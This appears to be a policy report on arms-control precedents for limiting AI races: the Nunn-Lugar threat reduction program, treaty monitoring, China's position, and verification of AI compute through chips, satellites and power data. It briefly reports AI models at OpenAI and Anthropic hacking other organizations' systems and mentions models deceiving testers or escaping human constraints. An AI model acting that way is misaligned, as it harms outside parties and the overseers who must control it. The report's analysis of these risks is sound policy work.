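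As President Biden was about to take office, Goodby and Koplow proposed a Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency, which would share its name with the Pentagon's program in the former Soviet Union. They thought it could support nuclear negotiations and advise on subjects such as cyber operations and AI, but they left open whether it should cover all of these or only nuclear weapons. They argued that a single-purpose agency would show that the country takes the subject seriously, give one senior official responsibility for it, and offer specialists a career. They compared it with the Space Force, which became a separate service for similar reasons.

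They also left open whether the agency would take over treaty inspections from the Pentagon and some work from the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. These transfers would bring money and technical staff, but they acknowledged that the agency would lose some of the benefits of being small. Absorbing part of the weapons complex could also give the agency a stake in the weapons it was supposed to limit.

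An opinion article in The Hill also urged Biden to bring back the arms control agency and included AI among the new arms races it should study. Holum suggested a smaller independent agency that would use another department's administrative services but have its own protected budget. A senior presidential assistant might lead it.

A White House adviser would be easier to create than a separate agency because a president could do it without Congress, and Goodby and Koplow were willing to start there. But the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* warns that a coordinator with few staff rarely has much effect while the departments still control the people and the money. In the 1950s, the president listened to Stassen, but that did not protect him from the secretary of state.

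None of these proposals is mainly about AI, and none explains how the agency would obtain information from AI companies. Goodby and Koplow warned that if a new administration waited until it had dealt with urgent business, the right time to create an agency might never come. Biden left office four years later without creating one.

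## Threat reduction inside the Pentagon: the Nunn-Lugar program

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could argue for fewer weapons but had no means of dismantling them. The Pentagon has engineers, aircraft and contractors, and since 1991 it has used a few of them for the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, often called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who proposed it. The program is the best evidence that a military department can carry out a mission of restraint, although nearly all the weapons belonged to other countries.

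### How Congress came to pay for it

In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners held President Mikhail Gorbachev captive for three days in a failed coup. Soon afterward, Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev in Moscow. Nunn asked whether he had kept control of the nuclear arsenal throughout the coup and did not find the answer convincing.

That fall Nunn and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed letting the Pentagon spend up to $1 billion on aid to the Soviet Union, including food and medicine. They withdrew the plan in mid-November because their colleagues did not want to vote for foreign aid. The economy was weak, and a Democrat had just won a Senate election in Pennsylvania by concentrating on problems at home.

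Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, gave them a better argument, based on a study he and his colleagues had just finished of how a disintegrating Soviet Union might lose control of its nuclear weapons. He briefed Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, on the findings on November 19, and a breakfast meeting of senators from both parties two days later. The new proposal was for $400 million, to be spent only on destroying, moving and guarding weapons. The Senate passed it within days by 86 votes to 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

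Joe Biden, then a senator, told colleagues that the United States would be "assisting ourselves". Opponents replied that the program was still foreign aid, and that Moscow could spend the money it saved on new weapons. Members of Congress repeated both complaints for years.

### From an agreement to an empty silo

The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* describes a much longer process than many members of Congress expected. They had thought American officials would fly in and quickly start taking missiles apart. Instead, the State Department first negotiated an "umbrella agreement" with the recipient country, which covered matters such as customs and the legal protection of American staff. The two governments then agreed on a project, how much the United States would pay, and what each side had to do. The Pentagon gave Congress at least 15 days'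 notice before committing the money. It then hired American companies and paid them as the work progressed, often over several years.

One of the best-known projects was at Pervomaysk, a missile base in southern Ukraine. *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Bernstein and Wood, 2010) describes a base that had hundreds of hydrogen bombs aimed at the United States and was itself a target for American missiles. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for dismantling and receive fuel for its nuclear power plants and security assurances. Crews took the warheads off the missiles and sent them to Russia by rail. Contractors then removed the missiles and destroyed the silos. In January 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry joined the Russian and Ukrainian defense ministers at the base to blow up one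 of the silos, and in June they returned to plant sunflowers.

### What the money bought

Joseph Harahan, a historian at the Pentagon agency that ran the program, wrote its official history, *With Courage and Persistence* (2014). In the foreword, Nunn and Lugar list the results in the former Soviet Union up to that time:

| Weapons | Total by 2014 |
|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear warheads deactivated | more than 7,600 |
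| Nuclear-capable missiles destroyed | more than 2,500 |
| Missile launchers destroyed | 1,187 |
| Bombers destroyed | 155 |
| Submarines destroyed | 33 |
| Chemical munitions destroyed | 1,675,097 |
| Chemical weapons neutralized | more than 4,129 metric tons |

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all given up the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. By 2012, Congress had provided more than $13 billion for the Nunn-Lugar program and related programs at the State and Energy departments. At its 2012 rate, the Pentagon spent that much in less than ten days.

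The figures for missiles and silos are reliable, because Americans could see the wreckage. The warhead figure doesn't show how many were destroyed, since a warhead counted as deactivated once crews had taken it off its missile. Russia dismantled warheads itself, in closed plants. A mid-1990s Cato Institute paper criticized this gap, saying that the program's central purpose of destroying nuclear weapons "remains unfulfilled" and that the program had become a Pentagon bureaucracy.

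It is also hard to know how many of these weapons would have been eliminated without the program. Harahan calls the existing arms control treaties "the key" to the program, because the Pentagon offered help so that the new countries could meet limits the Soviet Union had already accepted. Many of the missiles were also old. In Russia, American money probably made the reductions faster and safer but not much larger. The money may have mattered more in Ukraine, whose leaders had not yet decided to give up their weapons, although pressure from Washington and Moscow also influenced them.

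### Resistance in Washington and Moscow

The 1991 law let the secretary of defense take up to $400 million from existing accounts, including those for operations and maintenance, instead of giving the Pentagon new money. Every project therefore reduced the funds for something an armed service had already planned. The first Bush administration had not asked for the program, and some of its officials were reluctant to use it. The authority to transfer some of the money expired before anyone had spent it.

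Even willing officials would have started slowly, because three departments, and several offices inside the Pentagon, had to agree on what to do. Negotiations over the umbrella agreements also lasted through 1992 and 1993 because the two sides distrusted each other and the Russians kept their weapons programs secret. Spending never fully caught up with the plans. By early January 2002, the Pentagon had notified Congress of projects worth about $3.5 billion and had spent about $2.4 billion.

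Congress funded the program but kept adding conditions. It banned spending on housing for retired officers, environmental cleanup and the conversion of weapons factories to civilian work, and later banned spending on the destruction of conventional weapons. In fiscal 2000 and 2001, it also refused to pay for building a plant in Russia to destroy chemical weapons. The plant began operating in 2009.

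Under the original law, the president also had to certify that each recipient was committed to standards such as complying with arms control agreements. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration would not certify Russia because it doubted Russia's honesty about its chemical and biological weapons. New projects stopped for months, until Congress let the president waive the requirement. Enforcing it had meant leaving Russian weapons in place, and Congress dropped it in 2007.

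The complaint that aid freed Russian money for new weapons was reasonable. Russia began fielding a new long-range missile, the Topol-M, in late 1997. But it bought only a few each year, and without American help it might well have cut spending on security at its storage sites before cutting the missile. Perry answered that the program was "defense by other means". The Clinton administration argued that deactivating thousands of warheads this way was far cheaper than maintaining the forces needed to deter their use.

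Russian officials limited what Americans could see and did not always tell them what they needed to know. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant at Krasnoyarsk to dispose of liquid missile fuel, and learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel to launch rockets into space. It also spent more than $300 million on a fortified storage facility at Mayak for plutonium from dismantled weapons. The facility was ready in 2003 but stayed empty until 2006, and the two governments spent years disagreeing about how Americans could confirm that the plutonium had come from weapons. The program was more successful at destroying objects Russia had already agreed to destroy in the open than at work that required Americans to see inside a secret system.

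### Inspectors in uniform

The Pentagon already had some experience with arms control. In January 1988, a month after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a class of missiles, the Reagan administration created the On-Site Inspection Agency within the Defense Department. Most of its staff came from the armed services. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had commanded a unit in East Germany, one of whose officers was shot by a Soviet sentry in 1985. The arms control agency, the State Department and the FBI each supplied one of Lajoie's deputies.

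The new agency had less than six months to prepare. In July and August 1988 its teams checked more than 100 Soviet sites against the lists in the treaty. Other inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watched what came out of the gate. The agency's staff also escorted Soviet inspectors around American bases. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, including 846 American ones.

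Unlike Cooperative Threat Reduction, this work helped to eliminate modern American weapons. Lajoie's officers did it conscientiously, but Reagan and the Senate, not the officers, had decided that the United States should give up the missiles. The agency's task was to follow a detailed treaty and catch the Soviets if they broke it, which suited military officers well. Their good work on that task is no reason to think they would have proposed giving up the missiles themselves.

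### A budget and a home

The threat reduction program got its own line in the defense budget in fiscal 1994, so its managers no longer had to take money from other accounts. It also gained senior supporters in the Pentagon. Perry, who had worked with Carter on the original idea, became deputy secretary of defense in 1993 and secretary a year later. Carter ran the office that set policy for the program, and Lajoie later took charge of the program itself. Annual spending had risen sharply by the mid-1990s.

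The separate budget probably helped, but leaders who wanted the program to succeed arrived at almost the same time, and the umbrella agreements also took effect in those years. Nobody can say how much the budget line would have achieved under a hostile secretary, although the recent civilian harm program suggests it would not have been enough.

In November 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen announced that the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Defense Special Weapons Agency and the Nunn-Lugar program's managers would merge. The Defense Special Weapons Agency had long studied the effects of nuclear explosions and was already handling the program's contracts. The new Defense Threat Reduction Agency opened on October 1, 1998. It put the program's planners, its contracting staff and people who knew how to inspect missile bases under one director.

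Part of the agency's work supports combat. After American aircraft bombed Iran's underground uranium plant at Fordow in June 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, praised the agency's part in developing the bomb and two of its officers who had studied the site for years. Commanders therefore have reasons besides cooperation to value the agency, which makes it harder to abolish, but its director could still protect the combat work by cutting the rest.

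WIRED's *Pentagon Cuts Threaten Programs That Secure Loose Nukes* reported on a spending review in which officials considered cutting threat reduction and similar programs, with proposals ranging up to complete elimination. One Pentagon source said a cut of more than 60 percent would cripple the work. According to internal memos, any reduction would make it easier for adversaries to develop weapons of mass destruction.

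### Russia leaves

Russia had been a willing partner partly because it was poor. Its requests for help increased after the ruble collapsed in 1998, according to Harahan. Oil money later restored its finances, and in October 2012 it announced that it would not renew the umbrella agreement, which expired in June 2013. Russian officials said that the country could pay for the work itself and that the old terms were unequal. A narrower agreement kept some nuclear security projects going, but Russia ended most of those at the end of 2014, after its seizure of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the United States.

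By then the Pentagon had other partners. It had helped destroy chemical weapons in Albania and Libya, and it was improving security at biological laboratories in Africa and Asia. This work exposed the program to disinformation, which its founders had not foreseen. In 2022 Russia cited American support for laboratories in Ukraine to claim falsely that they were part of a secret biological weapons program, and Chinese officials repeated the claim.

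The program still exists. The Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) lists its work on biological, chemical and nuclear security, and on stopping the spread of weapons and materials. Congress provided $282.8 million for fiscal 2026, compared with $508.2 million in fiscal 2012. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $221.3 million for the program, a further cut of 22 percent, and nearly 250 times as much for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

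### The program against the five tests

The program's legal basis has been strong. Congress wrote it into law in 1991 and replaced the statutes with a new Cooperative Threat Reduction Act in 2014, after Russia had left the program. It has had its own budget for more than 30 years, though the amount now depends on a Pentagon with other priorities.

There is little evidence on how this work affected careers. Lajoie became a major general and held a senior post at the CIA after leaving the inspection agency, so arms control did not end his career, but he may have been an exception. The program's later work also needed more engineers and contract managers than rising combat officers.

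The Nunn-Lugar program did best on measuring success. Lugar's office kept a running count of destroyed weapons, which members of Congress could easily understand. No one could tell from the count whether the danger of war had fallen, and Nunn and Lugar admitted that it was "impossible to determine" what tragedies the program had prevented. But the count gave the staff a useful target, which an office for avoiding an AI race would badly need.

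The program had almost no influence over American weapons. Its managers could choose which Russian submarines to cut up but had no say in whether the United States built new ones. This probably explains much of the program's success inside the Pentagon. The armed services lost a little money in the first years but no weapons, while their main adversary lost thousands. Threat reduction was a side task that never forced the department to choose between restraint and winning.

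### China has not asked for help

China's position today is very different from Russia's in 1992. Its government can pay its AI engineers and guard its data centers. Few Chinese officials would welcome American contractors, and they might make public claims about such a visit like those made about laboratories in Ukraine. They also know that Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in return for security assurances and was later invaded by Russia, one of the countries that gave those assurances.

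American law would make it hard for the Pentagon to offer China a similar program. Since fiscal 2000, Congress has barred the Pentagon from contacts with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by exposing certain subjects, including advanced military capabilities and the department's laboratories. Threat reduction with Russia depended on visits to that kind of site.

The United States and China have cooperated on nuclear security, but not through the Pentagon's missile program. In the 1990s the American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Chinese scientists on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing weapons secrets from those laboratories, which ended the exchange. Cooperation later resumed, and in 2016 the two governments opened a training center for nuclear security in Beijing. China did not have to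 be weak to cooperate, and it was willing to do so when both sides treated the work as joint training.

### A shared fear

Fear of losing control is the condition closest to being met. In 1991 both governments worried that a bankrupt Soviet system might lose a warhead. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked into other organizations' systems. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to worry, because an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule.

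The same paper suggests that Beijing is probably more worried about a rushed American model than about any Chinese one. If so, the roles would be reversed. Russia let Americans into its bases because the weapons were there, whereas China might reasonably ask to look inside American companies. In a September post that the Center for American Progress treats as a signal of Beijing's terms, China's state broadcaster demanded that Washington first prove that any rules worked on its own firms. The broadcaster named Anthropic and called for outside audits. Congress agreed to pay for dismantling Soviet missiles, but it might be less willing to let Chinese inspectors into an American laboratory.

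Both governments also say they want to keep dangerous technology away from terrorists, which is closer to the original fear about loose warheads. Before the September talks, Bessent reportedly wanted guardrails that would keep powerful models from "non-state actors". But Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, and a model can't be guarded like a warhead once it has been published.

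### Counting, and finding the owner

Specialized chips are the closest AI equivalent to missiles that officials can count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, builds its draft treaty around these chips. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. This leaves open whether inspectors could check compliance with such a treaty.

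Even if officials could count every chip, they would still have to decide what to do with them. Russia was glad to be rid of missiles it could no longer afford, but China is buying all the advanced chips it can get and would not let Americans pay to destroy them. A program might pay to guard chips or monitor large clusters, but those are smaller aims than eliminating them.

Ownership is also more complicated for AI. One Russian ministry controlled the missiles and could commit them all with one signature, but the leading AI models mostly belong to companies. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so it could probably enforce an agreement on them if it wanted to. But the companies would still hold the technical knowledge, and their managers would have commercial secrets to protect from the American visitors and perhaps from their own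 government.

### Help that also makes AI stronger

Congress could support Nunn-Lugar at little risk because Russia could not use a missile whose silo had been blown up. But sharing some AI safety research with a rival would strengthen the rival as well as improve safety, and Dodge and Hochberg would probably not see such help as harmless.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. One is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which developers can use to make it respect freedom and equality or to make it repeat party ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help someone train it to do so. Research into how models work internally is meant to make them safer, but it has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best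 chips.

The owner of a safer system may also take more risks. American officials decided not to share with Pakistan the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons closer to readiness. By the same logic, a Chinese commander with a more reliable targeting system might give it a larger role in a crisis. Even if Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, RAND argues, a delay of just a few months could matter if AI starts to improve very quickly.

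The Center for American Progress takes nearly the opposite view. Like Rendall and colleagues, it wants countries to share methods for controlling AI. It does not consider these methods a lasting advantage, and it argues that the United States might gain from publishing such research even if China published nothing. Chinese developers could build the methods into the models they give away, which people worldwide would then use.

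Each argument is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. For example, a warning that a particular training method produced a model that deceived its testers helps a rival avoid an accident but gives it little other advantage. The Pentagon knows which capabilities it wants to buy, so it could help separate such findings from those that would help an army, though it would also have a reason to classify too much.

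### What an AI version might pay for

The closest published proposals are more modest than Nunn-Lugar. The Center for American Progress wanted the American and Chinese governments to commit to publishing their latest research on controlling AI, set up a working group of officials, scientists and companies, and agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down. It also suggested starting with a technical briefing on the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, with time for Chinese questions. None of this would cost much, and American companies would have to supply most of the information.

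RAND prefers to begin with subjects that reveal little about how to build a model, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States could also learn from China on these subjects, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some incident reporting. RAND also draws on the history of sharing nuclear locks, which worked with the Soviet Union partly because experts on the two sides had dealt with each other before. The lack of such contacts held back cooperation with China and Pakistan. Early meetings may therefore be worth funding even if they achieve little.

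Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends that the national laboratories, including Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center, take a leading part in unofficial and semiofficial talks with China. If those talks became impossible, it suggests turning to Britain and Japan instead. Sandia has an obvious interest in this advice, but a weapons laboratory volunteering for such work is also a sign that some people in the defense establishment want to do it.

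A budget for AI threat reduction could start with those meetings and add a shared set of tests for dangerous behavior, equipment for a secure incident channel, and grants to researchers in both countries who work on keeping AI under control. One precedent for the grants is the science centers that the United States supported in Moscow and Kiev, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their knowledge. Chinese AI researchers don't need the money, so the grants would have to attract them with interesting problems and the chance to publish.

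The original method might work better in countries that are building data centers faster than they can protect them. A government that lacked the skills to protect chips or models from theft could ask the United States for guard training, equipment and advice, as dozens of governments already do for their biological laboratories and nuclear material. China and the United States have done this kind of work together without having to open their own weapons laboratories to each other. They helped convert Chinese-built research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria to safer fuel, and by the end of 2018 the bomb-grade uranium from both reactors had gone back to China.

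## Whether a rival would reciprocate, and who would check

Converting reactors in Ghana and Nigeria did not require China to give up anything it wanted to keep, but limiting its own AI would. Advocates of winning the race rely most on the prediction that Beijing would refuse such limits, or accept them and cheat. Testing that prediction requires evidence about what China's leaders want and whether anyone would notice if they cheated.

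### What China is building

In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee published its proposals for the five-year plan covering 2026 to 2030. It told officials to spread AI through the economy and take the lead in applying it. It also called for faster development of uncrewed and "intelligent" combat forces, and of defenses against them.

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for fighting in which AI helps run weapons, intelligence and command. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) showed uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024 and found that the winners included many private firms and universities as well as the big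 state arms companies.

China is therefore competing in military AI, much as the Pentagon is. But this is only weak evidence that it would reject limits, because the Soviet Union agreed to limit its missiles while it was building them as fast as it could.

The civilian competition is also close. Zhou Li describes an intensifying "model race" in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance", 2026). Zhou reports that Kimi K3, released by the Beijing company Moonshot in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison, and concludes that the gap with the United States is narrowing. If so, an American pause would help China less than Dodge and Hochberg fear, since China is catching up anyway. But China would also have less reason to join a pause that left it in second place just as it was about to catch up.

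### What Chinese officials write about restraint

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations weapons conference. The paper asked countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and to keep weapons under human control. A Chinese government white paper on arms control took a similar position in November 2025.

China's more detailed proposals would restrict the PLA less. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Under their 2022 definition, such a weapon would be "unacceptable" only if it could not be switched off once started and had several other features as well. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so banning it would barely limit the PLA.

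China's nuclear record is also mixed. For decades it kept a few hundred warheads while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands, so it does not always try to match its rivals. But the Pentagon now expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has refused to join Washington and Moscow in talks on limiting nuclear weapons, and in July 2024 it suspended its nuclear discussions with the United States because of US arms sales to Taiwan.

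Chinese statements about loss of control have become much stronger. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. The essay also warns that AI command systems shorten the time for decisions, so a software error could quickly escalate a conflict.

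Qing blames the breakdown of trust between the great powers on "individual countries" that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs, and says this has held back cooperation on military AI. Qing proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Qing wants AI to stay under human control but does not ask anyone to slow down.

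An earlier article on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?", 2026), is similar. It treats the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as proof that the danger is real. Zhong blames it partly on America's market-led approach, and argues for speeding up governance rather than refusing AI.

The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan considers Qing's essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Publishing an essay takes little commitment, and this one serves Chinese diplomacy by blaming Washington. But censors usually keep alarming ideas out of Party journals, so its appearance at least suggests that Chinese officials can now raise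 the subject safely. They had already begun to prepare for some of the same risks, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A safety framework that Chinese regulators backed in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the dangers.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. They cite the AI policy scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people tied to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the policies that such a race would justify. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200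 chips under certain conditions.

Chinese companies are less restrained than their government. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Both ideas are close to the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat as a red line. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies believe in human-level AI but not yet in AI far beyond that level.

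The best evidence for Rendall and colleagues' view may be that the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all published the full weights of leading models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and publishing them lets anyone download and run the model. The Chinese government would probably have stopped these releases if it expected the models to lead soon to a decisive weapon. But it could change its mind quickly, and published models would not reveal a secret project.

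### Who in China would have to agree

Xi Jinping could commit China to a limit on AI more easily than an American president could commit the United States. He leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. But he would depend on organizations with different interests to carry out the promise.

The Foreign Ministry's arms control department writes the position papers and sends the diplomats but, like its American counterpart, does not control weapons. The PLA would have to reveal something about its AI programs, and it values secrecy partly because it believes its forces are weaker than America's. Xi has also removed several members of the military commission since 2023, so the remaining officers have a strong reason not to volunteer concessions to foreigners.

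China's Cyberspace Administration, which approves chatbots before the public can use them, could probably enforce limits on companies and would gain authority by doing so. The industry ministry and the economic planning agency want AI to raise growth. The Ministry of State Security hunts foreign spies and would be responsible for watching any visiting inspectors. China also has an AI safety association, a network of universities and research institutes set up in 2025 to deal with foreign safety institutes, but it has no power over these government bodies.

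Party security gives all of them a reason to fear uncontrolled AI. Chinese officials treat the Party's hold on power as the foundation of national security, and rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Party does not tolerate independent churches or labor unions, so it is unlikely to welcome an AI system that ignores orders. But the same concern makes it hostile to foreign inspectors and whistleblowers. An American engineer who reported a secret training run could hope for protection from a court or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about one could face execution for espionage. This supports Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that an agreement would be easier to enforce in America than in China.

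### The biological weapons case

The United States once gave up a class of weapons without waiting for its rival to do the same. In the 1960s the Army had stocks of germ weapons and a factory to make more. Public anger about chemical and biological weapons grew after thousands of sheep died near a nerve gas test in Utah in March 1968. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, asked for a review of the policy on them.

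Although many officers doubted that germs were useful in battle, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. Laird supported giving up the weapons, and on November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. Officials reasoned that nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

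The Army had destroyed its stocks by 1973. But in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, even though Nixon had extended the ban to toxins in early 1970.

Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

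The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that made vaccines and medicines while also developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn how large the program was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

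Soviet officials may never have believed that Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons program. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, who took part in arms talks with Moscow, reported that American counterintelligence had fed the Soviets false information that a secret program continued. If so, counterintelligence officers gave Moscow reason to doubt a promise that other parts of the government were keeping.

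The case is strong evidence that a rival does not always reciprocate restraint. It also shows that a defense secretary can start a renunciation that the service chiefs do not want. But the United States lost very little by the renunciation, because its nuclear weapons protected it whether or not Moscow cheated. In the trust dilemma's terms, *L* was so close to zero that Nixon hardly needed to trust Moscow.

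Some military uses of AI might be similar. If China secretly kept drones that choose their own targets, the United States would still have many other ways to defend itself and retaliate. Superintelligence is different if it would defeat a nuclear deterrent, since no other weapon could make up for that loss. Nixon's example therefore supports giving up particular dangerous weapons unilaterally, but offers little reassurance about a moratorium on superintelligence.

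The same equipment can grow vaccines or anthrax, and satellite photographs can't show which one a plant is making. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organization, exploited this for almost two decades. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would face the same difficulty in data centers, where the same chips can run a model for customers or train a prohibited one.

### How intelligence agencies became treaty monitors

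Limits on missiles were easier to check than limits on AI would be. When Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreements in May 1972, Moscow would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory, so each side monitored the other with its own "national technical means", a euphemism for satellites, radars and listening posts. Both promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide weapons from it.

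The CIA and other agencies had been counting Soviet missiles for more than a decade to help prepare for a war. Under the treaties, they also used the counts to monitor Soviet compliance. Analysts reported what they saw, and political leaders decided whether it broke the rules. The two governments took disputes to a joint commission, whose first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, was a former CIA missile analyst. In 1973 American satellites photographed new Soviet silos of an unusual design. Soviet officials said the silos were for launch control, not missiles, and later evidence satisfied the Americans. In 1983 satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the missile defense treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later.

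The agencies gained from this work. The ban on concealment made their ordinary spying easier, the treaties helped justify expensive satellites, and analysts joined the delegations and policy meetings. Senators also wanted the CIA's opinion before they voted. After the 1979 revolution in Iran, the agency lost two posts there that recorded signals from Soviet missile tests, and opponents of the second SALT treaty used the loss as an argument against it. China then let the United States install replacement equipment in Xinjiang, at stations run by Chinese technicians. China's leaders were willing to share monitoring with American intelligence when both countries feared the Soviet Union more than each other.

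An agency with a stake in monitoring doesn't necessarily have a stake in restraint, because it can win attention by finding violations as well as by confirming compliance. A president may not want to hear about either. In the mid-1970s, a House committee complained that Henry Kissinger had restricted the circulation of reports on possible Soviet violations. But agencies that monitor a treaty have to keep asking whether the rival is showing restraint, a question that analysts who only warn about threats may never have to ask. American agencies already have orders to study foreign AI, so they would need only a modest change in their instructions to start asking whether China is showing restraint.

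### What outsiders can observe of AI

Monitors could not check directly whether a country was developing dangerous AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that nobody understands the dangers well enough to write a precise ban, so they propose checking for large training runs instead. Looking inside a finished model does not solve the problem, because the methods for doing so do not yet give conclusive evidence that AI experts would all accept (Fujimoto and Benz).

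Most of the research therefore concerns computing power, which it measures in H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centers. The available methods complement each other:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Records from chip factories | New chips and their buyers | Smuggled chips, and older ones with no known owner |
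| Electricity grid data | Sites with as few as 16 chips, if they have their own meter | Sites behind a larger customer's meter or off the grid, and anything a government falsifies |
| A power meter at a declared data center | The regular rhythm of a large training run | The purpose of the run, and training elsewhere |
| Inspectors and cameras | Hidden rooms and missing chips | Sites that nobody has identified |

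In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide verification into tracking new chips, watching chips in known data centers, and finding chips that a country has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. The suppliers include the chip designers and factories in MIRI's draft treaty, as well as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the fast memory that the best AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible today. But China has its own factories making AI chips for Huawei, so monitors would need access to those as well as to the suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea.

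Older chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, many of them small. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could account for most of these, but about a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for several very large secret data centers.

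### Finding a hidden data center

A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if an owner is trying to hide a site, monitors could not rule out its existence even if it had 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

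A country could also spread a training run over many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. This takes somewhat more computing than training in a single data center, but satellite images would show nothing unusual.

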